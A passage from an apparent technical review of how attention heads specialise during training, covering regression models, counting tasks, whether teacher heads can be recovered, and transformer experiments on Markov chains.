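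In the emergence phase, the leading head's $\mu$ adjusts quickly to its $\omega$, and the other heads no longer matter for that task. A single equation remains:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}\approx\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{d_e}}\;\frac{1-d_i\omega^2}{2+A+1/A},\qquad A=\frac{\phi_i\,e^{d_i\omega^2}}{N\omega^2}.$$

For small $\omega$, $A$ is large and the right side is roughly proportional to $\omega^2$. The solution is then

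$$\omega(t)\approx\frac{\omega_0}{1-t/T_i},\qquad T_i=\frac{\phi_i\sqrt{d_e}}{\lambda_iN\omega_0},$$

which stays near $\omega_0$ for most of the time and shoots up as $t$ approaches $T_i$. The loss for the task drops abruptly at about this time. A strong or less noisy task emerges earlier. Halving $\omega_0$ doubles the wait, whereas the plateau of a narrow hidden-unit network lengthens only with the logarithm of the initial asymmetry.

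In the convergence phase, growth slows and the leading head settles at

$$\omega\to\frac1{\sqrt{d_i}},\qquad \mu\to\frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{1+e\,\phi_i\,d_i/N}.$$

For the simulated tasks, which have no noise, the limits are about 0.32 and 2.49. The other heads' output strengths for this task become negligible. Chen and colleagues call the result task allocation.

Their convergence theorem requires at least as many heads as tasks, long sequences, an input dimension proportional to the sequence length, and a small, decomposable initialization. For each task, one head's initial $\mu$ must also exceed every other head's by a fixed fraction. That head stays in the lead throughout training, so the initial weights determine which head learns each task. The warm-up equations treat each task almost separately, so one head can lead on two tasks. A one-to-one division therefore also requires a different leader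 for each task, and in the simulation head $i$ starts as the leader for task $i$.

Dividing the tasks lowers the loss because of the softmax. A head that compares inputs more sharply concentrates its attention on fewer examples, so its average is noisier. The noise depends on the sum of the squared attention weights, which is about $e^{S_{hh}}/N$ for $N$ examples. Chen and colleagues call $S_{hh}$ the head's attention budget and show that the best budget is 1. With 100 examples, the head then averages over the equivalent of about 37. A head that serves three tasks has to split this budget among them, but three specialised heads can each use a full budget on one task. By the leading-order formulas, the best single head in the simulated problem has about 45 per cent of the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and three specialised heads have about 21 per cent.

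Each leading head ends up identical to the best single head trained on its task alone. The optimality claim for the whole layer is weaker. When the tasks are alike and there are as many heads as tasks, the trained model's loss is within a constant factor of about $e\approx2.7$ of a lower bound. The bound covers only models in which all heads have the same budget and every pair of heads has the same $S_{hh'}$. With more heads than tasks, the result is close to the best possible only if the data are very noisy. Chen and colleagues did not analyse gradient flow with fewer heads than tasks.

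### Two heads with opposite signs

A better arrangement is possible within the constant factor, and ordinary training reaches one. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on softmax layers with one to four heads, trained from standard random weights on a single regression task with five input coordinates, 40 examples and a little noise. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 paper. The diagonal structure that Chen and colleagues had assumed emerged early in training without being imposed, with every number of heads, which supports that part of the 2024 analysis.

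The heads, however, did not behave as in the task-allocation theorem. A single head reached $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$, roughly as the earlier formulas predict. With two heads, one settled at $\omega\approx0.13$ and $\mu\approx3.5$, and the other at the negatives of both values. The negative head gives more weight to examples unlike the query, and the layer subtracts its output. The pair had a lower error than the single head.

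A short expansion explains why. When $\omega$ is small, the attention weights are close to uniform, and a head's output is approximately

$$\mu\Big[\bar y+\frac{\omega}{N}\sum_n y_n\,(x_n-\bar x)\cdot x_q\Big],$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the examples. The second term is useful, but $\bar y$ is irrelevant to the query, and the large $\mu$ magnifies it. A single head can only limit this damage by using a larger $\omega$, which costs it the noise described above. Two heads with opposite $\omega$ and opposite $\mu$ cancel $\bar y$ and add their useful terms. The result is one step of gradient descent on the regression problem, starting from zero and using centred inputs. In the approximate loss that He and colleagues derive, the best single head has an error of 0.27 above the noise level in this experiment, and the pair can reach 0.12.

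Layers with more than two heads computed the same function as the two-head model. In one run with four heads, one head was positive, two were negative, and the fourth had faded to zero. The two negative heads shared the role of the single negative head in the two-head model, and their output strengths added up to its output strength. According to the theory, the loss depends only on the total output strength of the positive heads and that of the negative heads, however each total is divided. Whether a head fades out depends on the random initialisation.

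He and colleagues expand the gradient for small weights to explain how the pair forms. One term changes all output strengths by the same amount until they sum to zero, and another moves each head's $\omega$ and $\mu$ towards the same sign. Later, higher-order terms make the $\omega$ values equal in size. The argument assumes that the weights already have the diagonal form, and the evidence that random weights reach this form comes from experiments.

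No negative heads arise in the 2024 analysis because of its initialisation. Chen and colleagues start each head with equal key and query eigenvalues, and their equations keep the two equal. Their product $\omega$ is therefore always a square and can't become negative. This initialisation favours one head per task, because a second head on the same task could only duplicate the first.

The difference matters even when there are as many heads as tasks. The table gives Chen and colleagues' approximate loss for two equal, noise-free tasks on separate coordinates, with ten examples per input dimension. The values in the last three rows are limits for small $\omega$.

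| Arrangement | Heads | Share of the untrained loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One head serves both tasks | 1 | 21.4% |
| Each head serves one task | 2 | 12.0% |
| An opposite pair serves both tasks | 2 | 9.1% |
| Three heads each serve both tasks | 3 | 4.8% |
| Each task has its own opposite pair | 4 | 4.8% |

With two heads, the opposite pair beats task allocation and reaches the lower bound for this case. Experiments by He and colleagues with two tasks show the same arrangements, although their tasks overlapped in two of six coordinates. Two heads formed one opposite pair that served both tasks. Four heads split into two pairs, each using only its own task's coordinates. With three heads, every head contributed to both tasks, and one was negative for the first task and positive for the second. Together the three heads computed the same function as the two separate pairs, but the exact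 pattern varied between runs. In these experiments, the heads divided cleanly by task only when there were at least two per task.

### Heads that take up one direction after another

The tasks in these models emerge at separate times only if their signal strengths, sizes or noise levels differ. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied a single regression task in which the order comes from the inputs. Three of the four also wrote the paper on saddle-to-saddle dynamics cited at the start for its general form of a layer. The inputs have a covariance matrix $\Lambda$ with unequal eigenvalues, so they vary more along some directions (eigenvectors) than along others. The layer omits the softmax and divides the scores by $N$ instead, which gives what researchers call linear attention. In the simplest version, each head has one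 key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and one value weight $v_i$:

$$\hat y_q=\sum_{i=1}^{H}v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q),\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n .$$

Many theoretical papers merge each head's key and query matrices into a single matrix $U_i$, which makes the output $\sum_i v_i\,\beta^\top U_i\,x_q$. Zhang and colleagues show that this merging changes how the heads learn.

With merged matrices, the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of the entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. Training from small weights passes one unstable point, where all weights are zero, then goes straight to the best solution with one abrupt drop in the loss. Only the sum of the $v_iU_i$ matters for the output. The equations also show that when the starting weights are very small, all the $U_i$ become proportional to one another and the heads then keep their relative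 sizes, so they share the whole solution in proportions set by their starting weights.

With separate matrices there are $2^D$ stationary functions for inputs of dimension $D$, one for each subset of eigenvectors that the layer could have learned. From small weights, training visits only $D+1$ of them, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. At each step one head grows while the others barely change. Its key and query vectors turn towards the next eigenvector, and all three of its weights reach the same size $v$, which follows

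$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-\lambda^3\Big(1+\frac{1+\mathrm{tr}\Lambda/\lambda}{N}\Big)v^5,$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The first term gives an escape time of about $\tau/(\lambda^2v_0)$ from a starting size $v_0$, so a direction with a quarter of the variance takes 16 times as long.

This growth law also explains why one head learns a direction alone. A merged head's contribution is a product of two factors, so near zero its weights grow in proportion to their size, and the ratios between heads stay fixed. A head with separate key and query multiplies three factors, so its weights grow in proportion to the square of their size. The head with a small lead then grows away from zero first, and by the time it has learned its eigenvector, little error remains along that direction for the others to reduce. The growth of $\omega$ in Chen and colleagues'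 warm-up phase is also quadratic.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theory with four heads, sequences of 31 examples and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and an end point at 0.14, and simulated curves from six random starts matched it. A model stopped after $m$ drops in loss approximately performs principal component regression, a standard statistical method that uses only the $m$ directions with the most variance.

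The assignment of one head to one direction depends on giving each head a single key-query pair, but real heads have several. In this model, a head's $R$ pairs share one value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn quickly. Each head then takes a group of directions. With eight input directions, heads with one pair produced eight plateaus in the loss, heads with two pairs produced four clear ones, and heads with four pairs produced two. Larger starting weights shorten every plateau, and at the largest scale tested the loss decays smoothly without any.

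Whether heads learn in sequence also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) extends the linear-attention equations to spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser. Under spectral gradient flow, the strong and weak components of a weight matrix change at more even rates, and all heads learn at the same time.

With the softmax added back, Zhang and colleagues still saw a single drop with merged matrices and several with separate ones, although they have no theory for that case. Later work does analyse softmax heads that learn from a fixed teacher in the same stepwise way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the relationship between head specialisation and saddle-to-saddle dynamics in realistic transformers as not yet fully established.

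### Sixteen heads that all learn to count

In the regression models, heads divide the work because there are several tasks or directions. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, gave the heads a problem with only one quantity to compute. Each input is a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. The model must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end token. The main experiments used a single attention layer with 16 heads. Training strings contained up to 100 of each digit. The researchers drew the numbers of 0s and 1s in the test strings separately from the range 151 to 200, so the model had to generalise to longer inputs.

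To see what each head had learned, Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to that head's output alone and measured its accuracy on the counting question. About half of the heads scored above 98 per cent, and about 40 per cent were close to chance. The successful heads attended about equally to 0s and 1s and largely ignored the 2s. The failed heads either attended almost only to one digit, so their output barely changed between strings, or attended to the 2s, which added noise. When the researchers overwrote the attention weights with the successful pattern, nearly all heads could count.

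The successful heads therefore do the same job, and Zsámboki and colleagues describe them as a pseudo-ensemble. As further evidence, they averaged the heads' accuracies, weighting each by the size of its output weights, and found that this average had a correlation of 0.72 with the whole model's accuracy. The data points are checkpoints between epochs 10 and 100 of four training runs, so some of the correlation may come from both quantities improving during training.

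But when Zsámboki and colleagues switched off all heads except one and kept the model's own output layer, 15 of the 16 heads did no better than guessing. A newly fitted classifier could count almost perfectly from three or four heads, while the model itself needed most of its heads for high accuracy and all 16 for a perfect score. Most heads push the output strongly towards either 4 or 5 whatever the string, and these biases balance only when the outputs are added up. Zsámboki and colleagues trace the biases to the end token, which the model must produce after its answer. The output layer has to combine the heads unevenly to get both the answer and the end token right. Switching heads off one at a time would have made every head look indispensable, even though many duplicate each other's counting.

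The duplication occurs even though simpler solutions exist. Zsámboki and colleagues constructed a model with one head and a one-dimensional embedding that solves the whole problem, but gradient descent never found a perfect head of that size in 650 attempts. Training heads together did not help them learn either. With a two-dimensional embedding, 9.7 per cent of heads trained alone passed the 98 per cent mark, compared with 2.0 per cent of heads trained in groups of 64. One likely reason is that all heads in a group are trained on the same error, so once a few have reduced it, the rest have little left to learn from.

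## Whether the teacher's heads can be recovered at all (2024 to 2026)

The regression models had no teacher heads to recover. In the direct counterpart of the hidden-unit experiments, a fixed attention layer generates the targets, so we can compare a student's heads with the teacher's. But many different sets of weights give the same attention layer, so we first need to know what a student could recover at best.

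### Weights that give the same function

Let $A_h$ be the product of head $h$'s query matrix and transposed key matrix, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and let $B_h$ be the product of its value and output matrices. A layer with $H$ heads computes

$$F(X)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}\big(XA_hX^\top\big)\,XB_h .$$

Relabelling the heads doesn't change the output, and neither does moving an invertible matrix between a head's query and key matrices or between its value and output matrices. A student can therefore recover at most the pairs $(A_h,B_h)$, in some order.

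Two heads with the same $A$ are harder to tell apart:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(XAX^\top)XB_1+\mathrm{softmax}(XAX^\top)XB_2=\mathrm{softmax}(XAX^\top)X(B_1+B_2).$$

Only the sum $B_1+B_2$ affects the output, so the two heads can split it in any way, just as student heads do when they share a teacher head. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) used such splits to prove that the outputs of a multi-head layer do not determine its parameters. If $B_1=-B_2$, the two heads cancel, so $A$ does not affect the output and cannot be recovered from it.

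*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) defines a canonical form that removes this ambiguity. The canonical form is obtained by merging all heads with the same $A$, adding their $B$ matrices, and discarding any merged head whose sum is zero. For example, a teacher with the four heads $(A,\,B_1)$, $(A,\,B_2)$, $(A',\,B_3)$ and $(A',\,-B_3)$ reduces to the single head $(A,\,B_1+B_2)$.

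A single layer has no other ambiguities. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if heads with pairwise different $A$ matrices add up to zero on every sequence of every length, then all their $B$ matrices are zero. If a student and a teacher compute the same function, their difference is a layer of heads that always outputs zero, so every $B$ in that layer must be zero once heads with the same $A$ are merged. Each head in the teacher's canonical form must therefore have a partner in the student's with the same $A$ and the same $B$. If the matrices also have full rank, as they do for almost all weights, the four matrices in each head agree up to the changes by $M$ described above.

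Kim and Kim extended the result to a learner that sees only one number per sequence, computed at the final token. They write a head as a matrix $W_h$ and a vector $v_h$, so that with the final token $q$ as the query, token $x$ has score $x^\top W_hq$ and value $x\cdot v_h$. Agreement on all three-token sequences is enough to fix the canonical form. Two-token sequences are not enough. If two heads have matrices $W$ and $-W$ and the same $v$, their weights on the first token add up to 1, as do their weights on the second, so the pair outputs $(x_1+x_2)\cdot v$ whatever $W$ is.

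The ambiguity also depends on how the model encodes word order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared two common schemes in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector to each token and leave the ambiguity unchanged. Rotary encodings, which many current language models use, rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so a matrix $M$ cancels only if it is compatible with these rotations. For a head with 64 entries per query, this reduces the freedom in the query and key matrices from 4,096 numbers to 64.

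These theorems cover only one layer and need exact equality on a rich set of inputs. A narrower set can allow more solutions, as in Yüksel and colleagues' Markov-chain task, although training on that task consistently finds the same one. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the corresponding question for deep networks with non-linear attention as an open problem.

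### Learning the layer from random examples

Even if the outputs determine the heads, finding them may take too long. *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (Chen and Li, 2024) gave the first algorithm with a guarantee for learning the teacher layer. Each input is a sequence of $k$ tokens with $d$ entries, each drawn at random from $+1$ and $-1$, and the learner sees the teacher's full output. The algorithm uses about $(kd)^{\Theta(H)}$ examples, runs in time $(kd)^{O(H^3)}$, and produces a layer whose average squared error is at most $(kd)^{-\Omega(H)}$. The theorem does not state that each estimated head is close to a teacher head.

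The algorithm starts with the heads as a group and separates them only at the end:

1. It estimates the sum of all the $B_h$ from the correlation between inputs and outputs. Chen and Li point out that a single head whose matrices start at zero would make the same estimate in its first gradient step.
2. It looks for inputs on which all teacher heads happen to attend in nearly the same way. On such inputs the output is almost a linear function of the estimated sum, so a linear regression can detect them. The ratio of two attention weights then gives a linear equation that every $A_h$ approximately satisfies.
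3. Many such equations confine the $A_h$ to a small region. The algorithm uses a point in this region to find inputs on which all heads attend to the same single token, which gives a much better estimate of the sum, and then repeats the second step.
4. It lays a fine grid over the space spanned by the $A_h$, tries every combination of $H$ grid points, fits the $B_h$ by regression, and keeps the combination with the lowest error on held-out examples.

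The $H^3$ comes from the last step. The space has up to $H$ dimensions and the grid needs a spacing of about $(kd)^{-O(H)}$, so there are $(kd)^{O(H^2)}$ points and $(kd)^{O(H^3)}$ combinations.

The guarantee also requires many non-degeneracy conditions. The $A_h$ must be similar in size, nearly perpendicular to one another and not too low in rank. The number of heads can grow only about as fast as $\log d$, and the sequences must be much shorter than $d$. Chen and Li argue that many of these conditions hold for generic matrices.

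They also proved that learning can be hard when there are many heads. The first result covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data that may contain small errors. Gradient descent with slightly noisy averaged gradients is one example. Any such algorithm needs either $d^{\Omega(H)}$ averages or averages accurate to $d^{-\Omega(H)}$, even for sequences of two tokens. The proof builds layers that compute parities (whether a chosen group of inputs contains an odd number of $-1$s), which are known to be hard to learn from averages. The second result rules out any polynomial-time algorithm when the number of heads grows polynomially with $d$, under a hardness assumption from lattice cryptography. But the hard teachers in these proofs violate the conditions of the algorithm, so teachers that meet the conditions might still be learnable in time polynomial in $H$.

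### Learning the layer from chosen inputs

A learner that can choose its inputs has a much easier task. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed this for one head. In a one-token sequence, the token gets attention weight 1, so $d$ such inputs reveal $v$. With two tokens, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, which the learner can invert, and about $d^2$ further inputs reveal $W$. With several heads, the output is a sum of sigmoids, which the learner can't invert.

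In August 2026 Kim and Kim solved the problem for several heads by repeating a token. Their inputs consist of one token $q+u$ followed by $n$ copies of $q$. Head $h$ gives the first token a weight of $r_h/(n+r_h)$, where $r_h=\exp(u^\top W_hq)$. After subtracting the output for $q$ alone, the learner has

$$\mathcal R(n)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{c_h\,r_h}{n+r_h},\qquad c_h=u\cdot v_h .$$

Each head contributes a fraction that blows up at a different place, $n=-r_h$. The learner can't use a negative number of copies, but the values at $n=1,\dots,2H$ fix the whole formula. Take two heads with $r=3$ and $1$ and $c=1$ and $2$. The four responses are 1.75, 1.27, 1 and 0.83, and the only ratio of a linear to a quadratic polynomial that fits them is

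$$\frac{5n+9}{n^2+4n+3}=\frac{3}{n+3}+\frac{2}{n+1},$$

from which we can read off both heads.

This gives each head's numbers for one choice of $u$ and $q$, but it doesn't show which numbers belong to the same head when the choice changes. To match them, the learner also queries sums of directions. Because $u^\top W_hq$ is linear in $u$, a head's value for $u_1+u_2$ equals the sum of its values for $u_1$ and $u_2$. If the directions are random, values from different heads satisfy this relation with probability zero. Once the values are matched, the learner can solve linear equations for every $W_h$ and $v_h$.

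The method recovers all heads in the canonical form up to relabelling, with probability one. It needs exact outputs, exact arithmetic and the number $H$ of canonical heads. It uses $4Hd^2-2H+1$ inputs of at most $2H+1$ tokens each. With eight heads and $d=64$, that is 131,057 inputs for 33,280 parameters, or about four per parameter. If the learner knows only an upper bound on the number of heads, the bound replaces $H$ in both formulas.

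The need for exact outputs is a serious restriction. When Kim and Kim computed the outputs to 180 digits, the method recovered every head of every random teacher they tried. When they rounded the outputs to standard double precision, about 16 digits, with $d=3$, it recovered the teacher in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, in one of 100 for four heads, and in none for eight. They also constructed two-head teachers for which an output error can produce an arbitrarily large parameter error. Part of the sensitivity may come from the interpolation, so a different method might tolerate more rounding.

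One of these algorithms searches a grid of candidate layers, and the other chooses artificial inputs and factors polynomials, so neither is ordinary gradient training. Chen and Li leave open the analysis of gradient descent on their problem.

### What gradient training recovers

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, trained heads by gradient descent on a task with known directions. In each sequence of $L$ tokens, one token at a random position is informative. Its average lies along a hidden direction $k^*$, while the other tokens average to zero. The target is the informative token's component along a second direction $v^*$, perpendicular to $k^*$. Their simplified head has two vectors of length 1, $k$ to find the token and $v$ to read it:

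$$f(X)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{erf}(\lambda\,x_\ell\cdot k)\;x_\ell\cdot v .$$

The erf curve replaces the softmax, which makes the average error computable, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the head selects tokens.

For one head, they proved that gradient descent with small steps and fixed $\lambda$ converges to $(k^*,v^*)$ or to $(-k^*,-v^*)$, which gives the same function, if $k$ starts perpendicular to $v$ and $v^*$ and $v$ starts perpendicular to $k^*$. In experiments with unrestricted random starts, the head recovered both directions when $\lambda$ decreased during training. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.9, $v$ aligned almost perfectly with $v^*$, but the alignment of $k$ with $k^*$ stopped at about 0.3 (1 would be perfect) and the error stayed high. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, the error ended low in every run, but in some runs $k$ had no overlap with $k^*$ and $v$ had none with $v^*$.

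In those runs the two vectors may have swapped roles. For small $\lambda$ the erf curve is nearly straight, so the output is close to a multiple of $\sum_\ell (x_\ell\cdot k)(x_\ell\cdot v)$, which doesn't change when $k$ and $v$ are swapped. Marion and colleagues' error formula supports this. With their settings, a head with $k=v^*$ and an overlap of 0.63 between $v$ and $k^*$ has an excess error (error above the noise level) of about 0.116, compared with 0.113 for the true directions and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

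They then made two tokens informative, each with its own pair of hidden directions, and trained two heads whose outputs were added. The inputs had 10 tokens of dimension 80, and training ran for 100,000 steps from 20 random starts. The excess error became low, but each head aligned only partially with the true directions. The alignment measure was generous because it compared each true direction with whichever head was closer to it, even if the same head was closer to both.

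The erf curve was not the only cause of the partial recovery. Marion and colleagues repeated the experiment from 10 random starts, using a standard transformer layer with softmax attention, two heads and a small feed-forward network. The error was again low and the recovery again partial, though somewhat better, especially for the directions that locate the tokens. The same kind of layer had aligned perfectly with one head and one informative token.

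Marion and colleagues leave open why the heads do not separate. One possible reason is that the value vectors can compensate for imprecise attention. Suppose that head 1 puts weight 0.8 on the first informative token and 0.2 on the second, and head 2 does the reverse. The layer then gives the right answer if the heads' value vectors are

$$v_1=\tfrac43v_1^*-\tfrac13v_2^*,\qquad v_2=\tfrac43v_2^*-\tfrac13v_1^* .$$

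The same calculation works for any two different splits of attention, so a low error doesn't require each head to find only one token. In practice the weights vary from input to input because the tokens are noisy. This variation shrinks as the input dimension grows, but at dimension 80 it would still reduce accuracy somewhat. Marion and colleagues did not test whether their heads compensated in this way. Sagitova and colleagues later studied a related task with several hidden features, in a model that averages the heads' outputs.

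## All heads learn one pattern, then split up: the transformer experiments of 2026

Marion and colleagues' two heads reached a low error without separating. In an ICML 2026 paper, Yüksel and colleagues trained transformers on a task in which the heads do separate. All the heads first learn the same pattern, and then each ends up with its own planted pattern.

### A sequence built from three groups of earlier tokens

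The training data are artificial sequences over a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The first 12 tokens of a sequence are random, and each later token depends on the 12 before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain of order 12. The 12 positions form three groups: the four most recent tokens, the four before those, and the four oldest. Let $x_t$ be the vector that represents the token at position $t$, with a single 1 among 50 entries and zeros elsewhere. The next token is then a random draw from

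$$x_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3}F_k\sum_{i\in I(k)}\alpha_i\,x_{t-i}\Big).$$

The set $I(k)$ lists how many steps back each token in group $k$ is, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one within each group. In the main experiment every weight is 1/4, so the inner sum is the average of the group's four tokens. The fixed 50-by-50 feature matrix $F_k$ turns this average into 50 scores, one for each possible next token. The next token therefore depends on which tokens are in each group, but not on their order within the group.

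The groups also differ in importance. Yüksel and colleagues drew three random orthogonal matrices, which rotate vectors without changing their length, and multiplied them by 28.9, 17 and 10, each 1.7 times the next. The recent group accounts for about 68 per cent of the variance of the scores, the middle group for 24 per cent and the oldest group for 8 per cent.

The rule that generates the sequences is the teacher. The student is a transformer with one block, three heads, internal vectors of 255 entries, and a small feed-forward network after the attention layer. It trains on 9,000 sequences, each with 20 tokens to predict. Training runs for 2,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser, using 3,000 sequences per step.

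### One head per group, and the alternatives

The most direct solution gives each group its own head. Head $k$ attends equally to the four positions in $I(k)$ and to no others, and its value matrix applies $F_k$. The sum of the three heads' outputs then equals the sum inside the softmax.

The queries and keys can produce this pattern from positions alone, by giving every position in the group a score of $\lambda$ and every other position a score of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a trained head can only approximate the pattern, which becomes exact in the limit of infinite $\lambda$. With four useful positions out of 32, $\lambda=5$ leaves 4.5 per cent of the attention on the wrong positions, and $\lambda=10$ leaves 0.03 per cent.

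The data do not require this division of labour. If the attention weights depend only on position, the scores are a linear function of the tokens, and the data fix only the matrix that multiplies the token at each position. Different sets of heads can produce the same matrices. Take only the two most important groups, and suppose that one head attends evenly to the eight most recent positions with value matrix $2F_2$, while another attends to the four most recent positions with value matrix $F_1-F_2$. Their sum is

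$$2F_2\cdot\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}x_{t-i}+(F_1-F_2)\cdot\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}x_{t-i}=F_1\cdot\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}x_{t-i}+F_2\cdot\frac14\sum_{i=5}^{8}x_{t-i},$$

which is the same as in the direct solution. The loss alone can't explain why training consistently found the solution with separate groups, because the alternatives reach the same loss. The preference must come from the way training proceeds.

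### Three heads over a thousand steps

At the start, the weights are random and each head spreads its attention almost evenly over all the positions available to it.

By step 60, after about 20 passes through the training set, all three heads attend mainly to the four most recent tokens. Some attention remains on the middle group, and the heads differ slightly because of their different starting weights. In this competitive phase, the three heads have nearly the same pattern, although a single head could represent it.

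By step 300, one head has moved to the middle group. The other two still attend to the recent group, and no head has learned the oldest group yet. The cooperative phase begins here, and the two heads on the recent group compensate through their value matrices.

By step 1,000, a second head has moved from the recent group to the oldest group, and each head has its own group. The step numbers come from one example run, but the events happened in the same order in the variations that Yüksel and colleagues tried.

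The final pattern differs from the ideal in one detail, because the heads put less weight on the most recent token than on the other three in its group. A transformer block adds its input to its output through a skip connection, so information about the current token reaches the output without any head copying it.

The heads here first learn the strongest pattern together, and then each later pattern goes to one head. Saad and Solla's hidden units instead start with a compromise between all teacher parts, and the heads in Zhang and colleagues' linear attention don't learn the first pattern together.

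### Which predictor the model resembles at each stage

Attention maps show where the heads attend, but not whether the model uses what they copy well. A head could attend to the middle group long before its value matrix had learned anything about that group. Yüksel and colleagues therefore also compared the model's predictions with those of simpler models.

They trained transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The 4-token model saw the recent group, the 8-token model saw the recent and middle groups, and the 12-token model saw everything that matters. At many points during the full model's training, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and those of each restricted model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

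The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, and finally the 12-token model, where they stayed. So at each stage the model had learned a new attention pattern together with its feature matrix. If the pattern had come much earlier than the matrix, the model could not have matched the 8-token model's predictions while the oldest group was still missing.

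Yüksel and colleagues repeated the comparison with the true formula cut off after one, two or three groups, and found the same order. The cut-off formula ignores older tokens, whereas a model trained on a short context learns to average over their possible values, which should make its predictions less certain. Since the same stages appear with both references, they are unlikely to depend on which one is used.

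Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), from the same laboratory, found such intermediate predictors in a harder task. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, they drew a new Markov chain for every sequence, so the model had to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. An $n$-gram model predicts a token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. When the data came from a 4-gram model, the test loss paused at the losses of the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram predictors before it reached the 4-gram value. Varre and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the gradient at weights representing these simpler predictors vanishes as the sequences and the weights grow without limit, so training slows near those weights. The heads in the first layer also began by all attending to the previous token, before one of them shifted to the token before that.

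### What the two phases need

To see which parts of a standard transformer might be responsible for this behaviour, Yüksel and colleagues removed layer normalisation, dropout, skip connections, the feed-forward network and the learned embeddings, and merged each head's query and key matrices into one. The stages changed little, whether they made these changes separately or together. They ran several of their further tests on the resulting minimal model, using a shorter chain with three groups of two positions.

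In Zhang and colleagues' regression models, merging these matrices removed the separate stages, but in the Markov-chain task the stages remain after merging. One likely reason is that the softmax makes growth self-reinforcing, because the gradient on a position's score is proportional to the attention the position already receives. In the regression models, the attention strengths stay fairly small, and the softmax behaves more like a linear function.

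Yüksel and colleagues next varied how much the heads differed at the start. They set the value matrices to zero and drew the entries of the attention matrices at random between $-u$ and $u$. Smaller values of $u$ slowed learning, as smaller initial differences do for hidden units. At $u=0$ the heads started equal and stayed equal, so the model learned only the first pattern, which in this task leaves about a third of the variance of the scores unexplained. Further training would reduce this only if one head were first perturbed slightly.

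Each feature matrix is $m$ times larger than the next, and $m$ controls how clearly the stages separate. The table shows the results for the minimal model and the share of the score variance that each group supplies.

| Factor $m$ | Share of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Stages in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | two |
| 1.3 | 51%, 30%, 18% | three, partly merged |
| 1.5 | 61%, 27%, 12% | three |

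With $m=1$, all groups are equally important. The model still learned one pattern first, then the other two at the same time. Which pattern came first depended on the random starting weights. A dominant group is therefore not necessary for one pattern to be learned first, but it is necessary for the other two to be learned at different times. Hidden units also separate one at a time only when the teacher's units differ in importance.

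### Smaller training sets end the process early

The main experiment has 180,000 tokens to predict and 7,500 entries in its three feature matrices. When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the number of sequences, the model passed through fewer stages before its validation loss (loss on sequences kept out of training) stopped improving. A model stopped at that point made predictions similar to those of a transformer with a shorter context. It had learned only the most important groups.

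With 600 sequences there are only 12,000 tokens to predict, or 1.6 for each entry of the feature matrices. Even when training continued until the model overfitted, the heads concentrated on the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, while the feature matrices fitted noise in the training data. The attention patterns were thus more robust than the feature matrices. This may explain why stopping early leaves a clean predictor based on the strongest groups.

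Yüksel and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage. A model that uses a shorter context has less to estimate, so with little data it can predict better than one that tries to learn the whole rule. Early stopping would then give a suitable context length without anyone having to set it. They have no theorem on how many sequences each stage needs. Catteau and colleagues later studied how many samples specialised heads need, rather than when they appear during training.

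The stages themselves do not depend on limited data. The minimal model also went through them when it received a fresh batch of sequences at every step, so that it could not overfit.

### Reordered groups, overlapping groups and extra heads

In the main experiment the most important tokens are also the most recent, so the heads might just be biased towards nearby positions. To separate importance from recency, Yüksel and colleagues made the furthest group the most important. They also changed the group sizes to eight nearby positions, four in the middle and two at the far end. The heads again learned the groups in order of importance, and the stages were easier to see.

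Yüksel and colleagues take the clearer stages as a sign that the sequential structure of the task affects learning. The group sizes may also have contributed. Averaging $n$ different tokens reduces the squared length of the result to $1/n$, so a group of two has four times the influence of a group of eight if their feature matrices are equally large. With the factor of 1.7 between matrices, the far group would supply about 83 per cent of the score variance instead of 68 per cent. The experiment rules out a simple preference for recent tokens, but it changed importance and group size together.

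Learning was still incremental when a group's two positions had uneven weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the heads attended more to the position with the larger weight.

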